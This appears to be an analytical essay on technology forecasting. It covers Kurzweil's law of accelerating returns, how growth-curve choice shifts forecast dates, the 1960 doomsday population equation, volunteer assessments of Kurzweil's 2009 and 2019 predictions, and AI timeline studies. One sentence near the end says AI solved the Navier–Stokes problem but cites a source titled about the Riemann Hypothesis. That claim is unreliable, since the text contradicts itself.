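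Measuring a decline can be as difficult as measuring acceleration. A widely reported study in *Nature* found that patents had become less disruptive, meaning that new ones more often built on existing work instead of replacing it. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) argue in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* that this finding is biased because the data begin at a fixed date and leave out some patents. Huebner has good evidence that innovation does not automatically keep pace with population, but his estimate that technology has reached 85 percent of its limit is no better supported than Kurzweil's trend line.

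### Changing history to test the law

Another way to test the law is to ask whether it would have held if history had gone differently. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call this a counterfactual resiliency check. They designed it for models that extend a pattern without explaining it, because such models have few stated assumptions to examine. The tester imagines a plausible change that the model does not include. If experts in geology or history would expect that change to break the pattern, either the experts are wrong or the model is incomplete.

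The law of acceleration doesn't predict when asteroids will hit Earth, but an impact could have delayed the evolution of life by millions or even billions of years. So could a nearby burst of gamma rays or a change in the sun's output. If the asteroid that helped to kill the dinosaurs had missed, mammals might have stayed small for much longer.

The second example is a hypothetical industrial revolution in ancient Greece. The Greeks had good mathematicians and a simple steam engine, and Armstrong and his coauthors find it conceivable that they could have started a small industrial revolution, though it would probably have been slower. When Armstrong published an earlier version of the test online, one reader replied that the revolution would have happened in Greece if engines and mathematicians were the critical ingredients. Britain also had cheap coal, and early steam engines burned so much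 fuel that animals were often the better choice. This makes the Greek example less plausible, but it gives little support to a law of acceleration, because it means the timing depended on where coal was available.

The third is another, deadlier Black Death that makes the European nations collapse before the Renaissance. Technology can go backward when a population shrinks or breaks up. The people of Tasmania, for instance, seem to have lost skills such as boat building because there were too few of them to support specialists. China and the Islamic world might have kept developing technology without Europe, but there is no obvious reason they would have kept to the same schedule.

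Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the law contradicts many accepted theories about planets, evolution and societies. They looked for evolutionary biologists or cosmologists who endorsed it and found none, although few had written about it. Since Kurzweil is not an expert in those fields, they judge that the law is "almost certainly in error" and best seen as a literary device.

They reach a very different conclusion about the narrower trend in computing. If Intel had gone bankrupt early or one transistor design had failed, other companies and designs could have taken over. They find few plausible histories in which technological civilization survived the last fifty years but computing did not grow exponentially. They accept that the trend may need a free market, in which case the test would have uncovered a hidden assumption.

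### How fair is the test?

One objection from Armstrong's readers is that imagination is a poor guide to what could have happened. People can imagine impossible things, and real history contains coincidences that few would have imagined. For example, after a very long time as hunter-gatherers, humans developed agriculture independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years. Someone applying the test might have said that farming could easily have come much earlier or later. Another reader suggested that farming became practical when the last ice age ended. If so, its date was less accidental than it looks, but the climate determined it rather than the pace of earlier progress.

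Another reader complained that Armstrong was harder on Kurzweil than on Moore. An asteroid that killed half of humanity in 1985 would have ended Moore's law too, but Armstrong and his coauthors test Moore's law only in scenarios where civilization survives. This is a fair criticism of the asteroid and plague examples. But Kurzweil's law can't be given quite the same exemption, because it is supposed to cover the whole history of life, including disasters, and one of the 28 milestones is an asteroid collision.

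Moore's law may also pass the test too easily. Armstrong and his coauthors note that nobody agrees on why the law works, which makes it hard to think of a way to break it. But that difficulty could reflect ignorance about the law rather than its strength. It also isn't hard to imagine the law running at a different speed, since chip makers might have invested less if they had set themselves a slower target.

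Kurzweil's best defense is that many of these changes affect only the constants of the curve, not its shape. An asteroid or a plague might delay everything without stopping acceleration, and a Greek industrial revolution might make everything happen earlier, but the general law could still hold.

A date forecast, however, depends on the constants. Suppose a worse plague had set Europe back a hundred years and progress had then followed the same curve. The law would still hold, but the singularity that Kurzweil expects in 2045 would come in 2145.

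Forecasters' data already include past delays, such as any caused by the Black Death. But forecasters have only one history from which to estimate the trend's constants, so they cannot tell how much those constants might have varied. Accidents between now and the forecast date can also affect the outcome. Over twenty years, wars, trade restrictions and lost funding matter far more than asteroids.

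The accident that would most affect Kurzweil's computing dates is a gap between one kind of hardware and the next. Without the general law, his evidence that a successor will arrive on time is that four earlier ones did. A simple rule estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n attempts as (s + 1)/(n + 2). For four successes in four attempts, this gives a five-in-six chance that the next successor arrives on time and a one-in-six chance that it arrives late or never.

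## What if the curve is not exponential?

If the successor to today's chips arrives late, computing will fall below Kurzweil's curve and his later dates will be wrong. They could also be wrong if it arrives on time, because growth may speed up more or less than he assumed. Both are examples of curve uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the shape of the growth curve. An error in the growth rate shifts a forecast date roughly in proportion to how far away it is, but assuming the wrong curve can make a distant date wrong by decades, or give a date for a level that the technology will never reach. Past data often cannot show which curve is right, because very different curves can fit the same early data.

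### Four curves through the same ten years

Most long-range forecasts use one of four growth laws, which differ in how the growth rate changes. The rate is a constant g in exponential growth, falls as an S-curve nears its ceiling M, and rises by a fixed percentage r each year in double-exponential growth. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the quantity x itself, and x reaches infinity at a finite date.

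The four curves below all start at 1 and reach 32 after ten years. The S-curve has a ceiling of 10,000, r is 3 percent a year, and k, which sets how sharply the hyperbola speeds up, is 10.

| Curve | Growth law | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Reaches a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | dx/dt = gx(1 − x/M) | 5.7 | 32 | 930 | 7,700 | never |
| Exponential | dx/dt = gx | 5.7 | 32 | 1,020 | 33,000 | year 40 |
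| Double exponential | dx/dt = ge^(rt)x | 5.0 | 32 | 3,400 | 1.9 million | year 29 |
| Hyperbola | dx/dt = cx^(1 + 1/k) | 4.9 | 32 | 6,700 | 1.4 billion | year 26 |

In year 5 the lowest curve is only 14 percent below the highest. If this technology had the same yearly shocks as the earlier example (a K of 0.2), chance alone would typically put the year-5 value about a third above or a quarter below a smooth line between the two end points, so a forecaster in year 10 could not tell which curve the technology was on. Twenty years later, the hyperbola is more than 40,000 times higher than the exponential, and it reaches infinity in year 34.

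Critics can confuse the curves too. Kurzweil claims that the twentieth century amounted to twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the next two such batches would take fourteen years and then seven. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess keeps halving the interval and finds that the fifteenth batch takes about eight hours, which he considers an absurd result of exponential growth. But 14, 7, 3.5 and so on add up to 28 years, so he has described growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil maintains, the intervals start out much like Bess's, at about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, but the fifteenth is eleven months.

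### What another curve does to Kurzweil's dates

The same comparison works for Kurzweil's forecast of how much computing $1,000 will buy. The curves below all match the level and growth rate that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000, and the hyperbola also matches the formula's acceleration in that year.

| Curve after 2000 | One human brain for $1,000 | All human brains for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10^20 calculations per second | 2027.6 | never |
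| Exponential | 2027.6 | 2067.7 |
| Double exponential (Kurzweil's) | 2023.8 | 2049.3 |
| Hyperbola | 2023.5 | 2046.0 |

Holding growth at its 2000 rate delays the nearer date by less than four years and the later one by more than eighteen. The second delay is nearly five times as long, although the later event is only about twice as far from 2000. A forecaster who is unsure of the curve can still give a fairly narrow range for an event expected in the 2020s, but can't put an upper limit on the date of one expected in the late 2040s.

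Kurzweil had some reason to expect acceleration. In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six series on data storage, transmission and computing speed, five of which began in the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant growth rate for all six and found the data consistent with growth whose doubling time shrinks. They did not use the result to date an event, and they questioned whether such trends could last.

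Since 2005, the price of computing has improved more slowly than Kurzweil's 2001 formula predicted. His 2024 figures show an 11,200-fold improvement in about eighteen years. The formula, in which the growth rate itself rises, implies about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. Even if the growth rate had stayed at its 2000 level, the improvement would have been about 31,000-fold.

Other measurements show slower progress. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, which would give about a 150-fold increase in eighteen years. They counted ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so their figure leaves out much of the gain from AI chips that work with less precise numbers. The gap between 150-fold and 11,200-fold shows how much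 measured progress depends on which calculations are counted. Neither figure supports the accelerating curve, but either could fit a slower exponential or the early part of an S-curve.

### Where does an S-curve level off?

An S-curve reaches a threshold far below its ceiling at almost the same time as an exponential would. Growth that starts from a low level reaches half the ceiling one doubling time later than an exponential. The delay is 3.3 doubling times at 90 percent of the ceiling and 6.6 at 99 percent. For a technology that doubles every two years, those delays are about 2, 7 and 13 years. A threshold above the ceiling is never reached, so the forecaster mainly needs to know where the ceiling is.

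Early data contain very little information about how high a technology's ceiling is. On a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the growth rate is g(1 − x/M), where g is the initial growth rate, x is the current level and M is the ceiling. When a technology has reached 5 percent of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only 5 percent. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the rate would have fallen by half a percent. To tell these two cases apart, a forecaster would have to detect a difference of less than 5 percent in the growth rate, but in the earlier example, ten years of data left an error of 18 percent.

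Modis and Alain Debecker fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure how uncertain such fits are (*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, 1994). Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence. That is reasonably good, but halfway up the curve the percentage growth rate has already fallen by half. According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), some forecasters don't trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint.

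S-curve fits also tend to set the ceiling too low. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) warns that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this worse. To compensate, Modis fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected 95 percent error, which is fair, but someone who fits an S-curve to be cautious may still predict the end of growth too soon.

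An S-curve forecast also depends on which quantity the forecaster expects to level off. Modis describes two ways of fitting Microsoft's revenue. If the company is a lasting institution, its yearly revenue should level off. If it is more like a product with a limited market, its total revenue since its founding should level off, so its yearly revenue should rise and then fall. In 2007 he preferred the second forecast and thought the market might be half full, unless Microsoft changed so much that it became a different "species". Its revenue has since grown several-fold, largely from businesses such as cloud computing that were small or nonexistent then. Modis could say that his exception applied, but the fitted ceiling would then be a forecast only for Microsoft's older businesses.

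### When the next paradigm arrives

Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection by arguing that a new paradigm takes over when an old one levels off. Critics often compare technology to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil replies that technology's resources are relatively unbounded, and he does not expect the physical limits of matter and energy to stop the growth of computing in this century. In 2001 he listed three-dimensional silicon chips, nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computers as possible next paradigms.

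A long list of candidates makes it more likely that one will work, but it helps less in predicting when, because a technology still in the laboratory has no price record to extend. Modis calculates that in an orderly succession, the new process has completed about 3 percent of its growth when the old one has completed about 90 percent. A forecaster could use this as a rough check on whether a successor is on schedule, but the successor need not arrive at that point.

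American oil shows how long a new method can take to overtake an old one. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits an S-curve to cumulative US production of crude oil by the traditional method. Because the data cover 85 percent of the curve, the margin of error is only 2.8 percent for the ceiling and three months for the midpoint, which is June 1976. Total American production peaked in 1970 and declined for most of the next four decades. Hydraulic fracturing, which extracts oil from rock that older wells could not exploit, then raised production to a new record in 2018. A forecaster in 1970 could have correctly predicted that a new method would eventually take over, but could not have told from the old curve that this would take almost fifty years.

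Computing has had no comparable gap so far. By the rule at the end of the last section, there is a 71 percent chance that the next two paradigms will both arrive on time. This record is strong enough to justify extending the trend past the end of Moore's law, but a 95 percent interval would have to include a long delay.

### More research for each doubling

Growth can also slow down without any ceiling. The philosopher David Thorstad argues this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which disputes the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people. Riley Harris's summary of the paper lists several reasons for doubt, beginning with diminishing returns, since researchers find the easy ideas first. Chip makers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 only by spending far more on research, and by one leading estimate the productivity of that research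 fell eighteen-fold.

An eighteen-fold fall in research productivity over 43 years means research effort had to grow by about 7 percent a year to keep the doubling time at two years. Productivity halved with roughly every five doublings. If this continued but effort stopped growing, the next thousandfold improvement would take about 42 years instead of 20. Chips would keep improving without limit, but each doubling would take longer than the last. A forecaster who looked only at the straight line on the logarithmic chart would have missed that it depended on growing spending.

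Thorstad also argues that more computing does not bring proportionally more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Harris reports that Neil Thompson and colleagues found exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. Thorstad is right that a threshold in calculations per second does not translate directly into one for intelligence, but linear gains can still be fast if the scale is logarithmic. In chess ratings, for example, every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent.

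In the discussion of Harris's summary, one reader objects that diminishing returns do not rule out even hyperbolic growth. If machines can do most kinds of work and economic output can buy more of them, research effort may grow faster than ideas become harder to find. Another participant replies that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, only one of several reasons to demand a strong argument for the singularity, and that he finds the existing arguments too weak. Both sides accept that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about how fast research effort can grow, which a trend line fitted to the results cannot show.

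### An infinite population on 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbolic forecast was for a date that passed a few weeks ago. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated when the human population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

They knew that biologists usually expect an S-curve, because crowded animals compete for food, and that such curves fit fruit flies in milk bottles. But they argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against nature, and so may grow faster instead of slower. They let the growth rate rise with the population and obtained

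N = K/(T − t)^k,

where N is the population, t the year and T the date at which N becomes infinite. They fitted this to 24 population estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958. The result was T = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, with a typical deviation from the data of about 7 percent.

With k so close to 1, the population doubles in about half the time that remains. Doubling should have taken 34 years in 1960, when 67 years were left, and less than six in 2016. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November. According to a *Science* report reproduced in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked for a suitable day near the middle of the range and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday.

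Demographers criticized the paper, pointing out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time. But the formula did well for more than thirty years. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms notes that in 1994, about halfway to doomsday, the population was ahead of the formula's prediction. The historian Alan MacEachern says the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993, as reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

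The mechanism behind the formula had failed long before that. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that the population's growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper appeared. The rate was then about 2 percent a year, while the formula required only 1.5 to 1.7 percent. The population therefore rose above the curve, and the curve took decades to catch up, even though the formula required growth to accelerate and actual growth was slowing. By 1993 the formula required almost 3 percent a year, about twice the actual rate. Anyone who checked only the population's size would have noticed the change about twenty-five years late.

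After that the forecast failed quickly. The formula gives a population of more than 25 billion for 2020, when the actual figure was under 8 billion. On 13 November 2026 the world had a little over 8 billion people, and the greater worry in many countries was low birth rates. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

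That is a little unfair, because von Foerster and his coauthors ended the paper by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady. They calculated that the birth rate would have to fall to about half its 1960 level, and it has since fallen by roughly that much. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster meant the date tongue-in-cheek. He wanted to show that a fixed model is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself, and that people should act before the planet's limits stopped population growth. But the paper's margin of error is a real statistical result, which leaves the question of how a forecast with no chance of coming true could have such a small one.

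### Why the margin was so small

If the curve is a hyperbola, uncertainty about the threshold hardly affects the forecast date. By the 1960 formula, the population reaches 10 billion in 2008, 100 billion in early 2025 and a trillion in September 2026. Two people who expected disaster at 100 billion and at a trillion would have disagreed about its date by less than two years. Kurzweil's similar argument, that large errors about the brain cause only small delays, is even stronger on a hyperbola.

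The margin also shrinks automatically as the date approaches. If the growth constants are right, a 7 percent error in the latest population estimate moves the date by about 7 percent of the time remaining. That was nearly five years in 1958, close to the published margin, and would have been a little over two years by 1994. A forecaster who kept refitting the curve could have become steadily more confident in the date even though people were having fewer children.

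Von Foerster and colleagues also described their forecast as a short extrapolation, only 4 percent beyond their last observation. It was short in years, but most of the growth they predicted lay outside the data. On their curve, the population had doubled fewer than five times in the two millennia covered by the data, and it would have had to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

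They support the date by calculating how closely earlier rulers could have predicted it from the population figures of their own times. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These calculations compare each ruler's date with the date from the 1960 fit, not with anything that happened, so they are not a record of improving forecasts. They show that the data had followed one curve for a long time, but not whether the data would continue to follow it.

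The margin of 5.5 years covered only errors in the three constants. If a forecaster had been 80 percent confident that the curve was a hyperbola, which would have been generous, a 95 percent interval would still have had to extend to "never", however precisely the constants were known.

### Later hyperbolas, and a staircase

Korotayev's re-analysis of Kurzweil's milestones uses nearly the same formula for the pace of major events, and the pace becomes infinite at about 2029. A list that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled independently gives about 2027. The curves fit extremely well, but Korotayev gives no prediction interval that allows for a wrong curve or a biased choice of events. The choice of events could also explain the dates, just as the list drawn up in 1800 pointed to a singularity in that year. Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion and thinks the date may mark the point where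 acceleration gives way to slower change.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a hyperbolic law to estimates of the world's economic output since 10,000 BC, but adds random shocks that can push growth off course for long periods. The model therefore gives a distribution of dates instead of a single one, and output becomes infinite by 2047 in half the cases. Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output and takes it as a sign that something is missing from the model. His distribution represents the uncertainty better than a margin on T alone, but it still assumes that output keeps accelerating on average. World output has grown more slowly since the 1970s than in the 1960s, partly because population growth has slowed.

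The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits two million years of world output with three periods of steady exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before, and output increased by a factor of a few hundred before the next began. If the pattern holds, another, faster period could start within the next century, with the economy doubling in days instead of years.

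Hanson calls this only a weak suggestion, and he gives a century for the date, while the hyperbolic forecasts give a particular year. His wider range is more believable. If growth is hyperbolic, it should already be speeding up noticeably as the date approaches, so a forecaster who sees no acceleration has evidence against the hyperbola. An uneventful decade is little evidence about when the next step of a staircase will come, because growth stays steady until then. Hanson has only two earlier steps, the beginnings of farming and industry, from which to estimate the date.

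## What happened when Kurzweil's dates arrived?

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail to be checked. Volunteers judged a little under half of his predictions for 2009 correct, and about a quarter of those for 2019. Some of the missing technologies arrived several years late, and computing is not yet as cheap as he expected. But AI has stayed close to his schedule, so it is hard to say how much credit his method deserves.

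### Nine volunteers and 172 statements

Armstrong began by checking ten of the predictions for 2009 himself and found five at least partly true. To avoid relying on one person's judgment, he then split the predictions for that year into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to assess them. Nine volunteers rated statements in random order as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. They made 531 assessments, about three per statement. One volunteer rated all 172, but Armstrong and colleagues found that giving every volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point.

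*Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (Armstrong, 2013) includes the instructions given to the volunteers. They were to count a statement as true if it described the United States by 2011, two years after Kurzweil's date, and was clear enough that someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. They were not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt where his wording was vague, or mark him down for obvious predictions.

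The volunteers called the statement true or weakly true in 228 of the 531 assessments (43 percent) and false or weakly false in 46 percent. They could not decide in the rest. The paper gives 42 percent instead of 43 because it adds two rounded figures. A second group, on the website Youtopia, made 204 assessments and called the statement true or weakly true in 30 percent and false or weakly false in 57 percent. Those volunteers chose which statements to rate and did not work blind, so their result is less reliable.

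*Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (Armstrong, 2013) says that even 30 percent is much better than chance, because these were not simple yes-or-no questions. Readers asked what chance would mean for such predictions. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that most local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true, but thought the second was only trivially true. A book with enough predictions like the second could score well without much foresight. The best comparison would be with what other people expected in 1999. One reader, as a high school student, had marked in the book's margins which predictions seemed right, and those notes may be such a record.

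### Why Kurzweil's own score is twice as high

In January 2010, Kurzweil announced that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were correct or "essentially correct", according to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, John Rennie's critique in IEEE Spectrum. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) divided the same material into 147 predictions and counted 127 of them, or 86 percent, as correct or essentially correct.

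Late predictions explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment and that of Armstrong's volunteers. Kurzweil rates a prediction "essentially correct" if it will probably come true within a year or two, and the volunteers also allowed two years. He puts only 12 of the 147 predictions in this class and rates another 78 percent "entirely correct."

Most of the difference seems to come from how Kurzweil reads his own words. He marks as correct his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, citing music players clipped to sleeves and a line of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He gets close to a dozen by counting the printer on the desk, and he expects to pass that number soon by counting each processor core separately.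 He says that three-dimensional chips are in common use, but Rennie cites a market survey's forecast that they would make up only about 6 percent of the market outside memory chips by 2015.

Rennie mainly objects that loose readings of Kurzweil's predictions leave little worth predicting. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be so small. If smartphones count as computers that have disappeared, many people in that audience already had one in their pockets.

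The two sides also counted differently. If three claims depend on a fourth that fails, Armstrong may record four failures where Kurzweil records one. The volunteers may not have known how widespread the newest products were, and Kurzweil may overestimate this. One reader suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence to see how many ratings they would change, which would have separated mistakes of fact from disagreements about wording. The examples in Kurzweil's essay suggest that most of the gap comes from disagreements about wording.

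### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. He had 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement. The volunteers made 3,078 assessments, nearly six times as many as before. The pandemic was changing daily life while they worked, so he asked them to judge the world as it had been in 2019.

| Rating | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
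|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | just over 50% |

The volunteers typically differed from one another by about one step on the five-point scale, so the low score does not come from a few harsh judges. They agreed completely on only five statements, all about virtual reality, and rated all five false. These included predictions of phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch across the whole body. They rated the statement that an underclass would still exist as the most accurate.

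Kurzweil repeated one large mistake, about virtual reality, in many forms. He also expected computers to use carbon nanotube circuits, but manufacturers still use silicon. A reader who had graded the earlier predictions and skimmed the ones for 2019 thought that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and did much better on software. Neural networks and speech recognition software were in wide use by 2019, as he had predicted.

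The fall from 43 to 24 percent is probably evidence that errors grow with the forecast horizon, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the 2009 predictions, unlike the 2019 ones, had two extra years to come true. Judging by Kurzweil's own list, about 8 percent of the 2009 predictions probably needed the extra time. If the volunteers had agreed, the score at the end of 2009 would have been about 35 percent, and the extra time would account for two-fifths of the fall. By the standard of the studies that allow an error of 30 percent of the horizon, the 2019 predictions would have had until 2025.

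The statements also depend on one another. If they were all independent, a gap of 19 percentage points would be more than three standard errors, far too large to be luck, but it would be less than two if they came in groups of four that were either all right or all wrong.

The later predictions were also more ambitious. A forecaster who predicts small changes for one date and a transformed world for another will do worse on the second, even if the dates are equally far away. Correcting for this would require knowing how likely each prediction seemed in 1999, which is hard to judge in hindsight. For example, the prediction that an underclass would survive seems safe now, but Armstrong points out that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes.

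### Late or simply wrong?

In these scores, a prediction that came true in 2012 counts the same as one that will never come true. Predictions that came true late are more useful for assessing his dates because they show how far off Kurzweil was.

The clearest case is Kurzweil's prediction that the best supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. In his 2010 essay, he says this was off by only a few years, because IBM was already building such a machine for 2012, and he quotes a critic who called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". Both views have some merit, because the date was off by three years, or 30 percent of the ten-year horizon, but the forecast of what computers could do in 2009 was much less accurate. Even in late 2010, the fastest computer in the world was nearly eight times too slow.

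Other delays were longer. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate speech to be in common use by 2009. The first popular translation apps appeared that year, but using a phone to translate ordinary conversation became practical only in the later 2010s. Stacked memory chips became standard at about the same time. Both were roughly eight years late on a ten-year forecast. At least one of his predictions came true early. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

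If delays of 30 to 80 percent were typical, the singularity he forecast in 2005 for 2045 would come between 2057 and 2077. This is a very rough estimate from a few cases, and it is probably too optimistic about his predictions as a whole, because it leaves out technologies that have not arrived yet, some of which may never arrive. Highways that steer cars are unlikely now that cars can drive themselves in some cities using their own sensors. His forecast that the American economy would grow continuously through 2019 cannot come true late, because the recession of 2008 interrupted that growth.

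Readers of the 2019 results suggested that Kurzweil might be about ten years late every time, in which case most of his 2019 predictions should be true by 2029. They also suggested that everything might take twice as long as he says, in which case the predictions should be true by 2039. Armstrong doubted that the errors were so regular. A prediction that comes true late may also have been right about the technology. Two of the 2019 predictions, that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place remotely, came true within a few months in 2020. The technology had been ready for years, but people had not wanted to use it that way before the pandemic forced them to.

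### The thousand-dollar brain

Kurzweil's dates for AI start from the price of computing. In 1999 he expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain by 2019, according to the list *Some of Kurzweil’s predictions in 1999 about 2019*. In 2001 his formula put this milestone in late 2023. Both times he assumed that the brain's capacity was 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

By 2023, $1,000 in the money of 2000 was worth nearly $1,800. One of the fastest graphics processors that a consumer could buy for that much was Nvidia's RTX 4090, which came out in late 2022 at $1,599. It performs about 8 × 10^13 ordinary 32-bit operations per second, which is 240 times too few. With the less precise 8-bit numbers that AI programs often use, it manages about 6.6 × 10^14, which is 30 times too few. The second comparison is fairer to Kurzweil, since his forecast counted simple calculations of the kind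 needed to imitate neurons. (Both comparisons leave out the cost of the rest of the computer.)

A 30-fold shortfall is about five doublings. At the 16-month doubling time that Kurzweil reported in 2024, the milestone would come around 2030. The 240-fold shortfall is nearly eight doublings. At the doubling time of two and a half years that other researchers measured for 32-bit arithmetic, the milestone would come in the early 2040s. So his best-known hardware date was wrong by seven to twenty years.

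His lowest estimate of the brain's capacity, however, was 10^14 calculations per second. By that standard, the 2023 forecast was roughly right about when a $1,000 computer would match the brain. Better measurements of graphics processors cannot settle whether the forecast was right, because scientists still disagree about how much the brain computes.

### From computing power to ability

AI did not fall behind Kurzweil's schedule along with the hardware, as it should have if its ability depended on what $1,000 can buy. He had expected the software for human-level AI to take until the end of the 2020s. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could already write working programs and pass professional exams, though it also made elementary mistakes.

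One reason is that AI companies spent tens of millions of dollars or more on training a single model instead of waiting for computing to become cheap. By common estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which a human brain would perform in 32 years at the speed Kurzweil estimated. The price of a personal computer was the wrong threshold because a company willing to spend 100,000 times as much can reach the same amount of computing about 17 doublings earlier.

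Kurzweil also expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, but companies instead trained large neural networks on text. His date for AI still looks reasonable, even though he was too optimistic about the price of hardware and wrong about where the software would come from. That is weak evidence for his calculation, since the errors may have canceled out by luck. It is better evidence for his more general belief that people would find some way to turn plentiful computing into intelligence. Many of his critics correctly objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do this, but that mattered less than they thought.

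Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on it. Short versions of the test are no longer very difficult for AI models. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges exchanged messages for five minutes with a person and with the model GPT-4.5, and took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. The bet's version is harder because the judges interview each candidate for two hours.

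Kurzweil has already prepared for a near miss. In a film he made, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He concedes that Kapor would then win the bet, but argues that his vision would still be essentially correct, because Kapor implied that Kurzweil was off by centuries. That is a fair way to compare the two men, but it is too loose a standard for date forecasts, since almost any date looks accurate compared with "never".

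The test is also only one of many possible thresholds for human-level AI. By late 2026 AI had helped to solve mathematical problems that had defeated people for generations, including the Navier–Stokes problem in September (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). A machine doesn't need to solve such problems to pass as a person in conversation. A single date such as 2029 works only if machines reach human level at most things at about the same time, and so far they have not.

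### Effort, insight and ninety-five dates

Whether more computing leads to an ability on a predictable date depends partly on whether the remaining work needs effort or insight, a distinction Armstrong and Sotala drew in 2012. Effort, which they call grind, is easier to predict, although project managers predict it well mainly for projects other than their own. But a forecaster first has to show that effort is enough. They think plans to copy a human brain in software come closest to showing this, because the steps are known and mostly require better scanners and faster computers. If AI needs an insight instead, its date would be easier to predict if any one of several ideas were enough, but they saw no good reason to assume this.

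They analyzed the 95 AI forecasts that gave dates, out of 257 predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, using the midpoint where the author gave a range. The standard deviation was 26 years, excluding dates after 2100. The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the author's expected death.

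The most quoted result, that experts' dates look the same as those of other people, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Several people, Kurzweil among them, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. In a post of the same title, Sotala (2016) confirms the error and blames a misunderstanding about what the data meant. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

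| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

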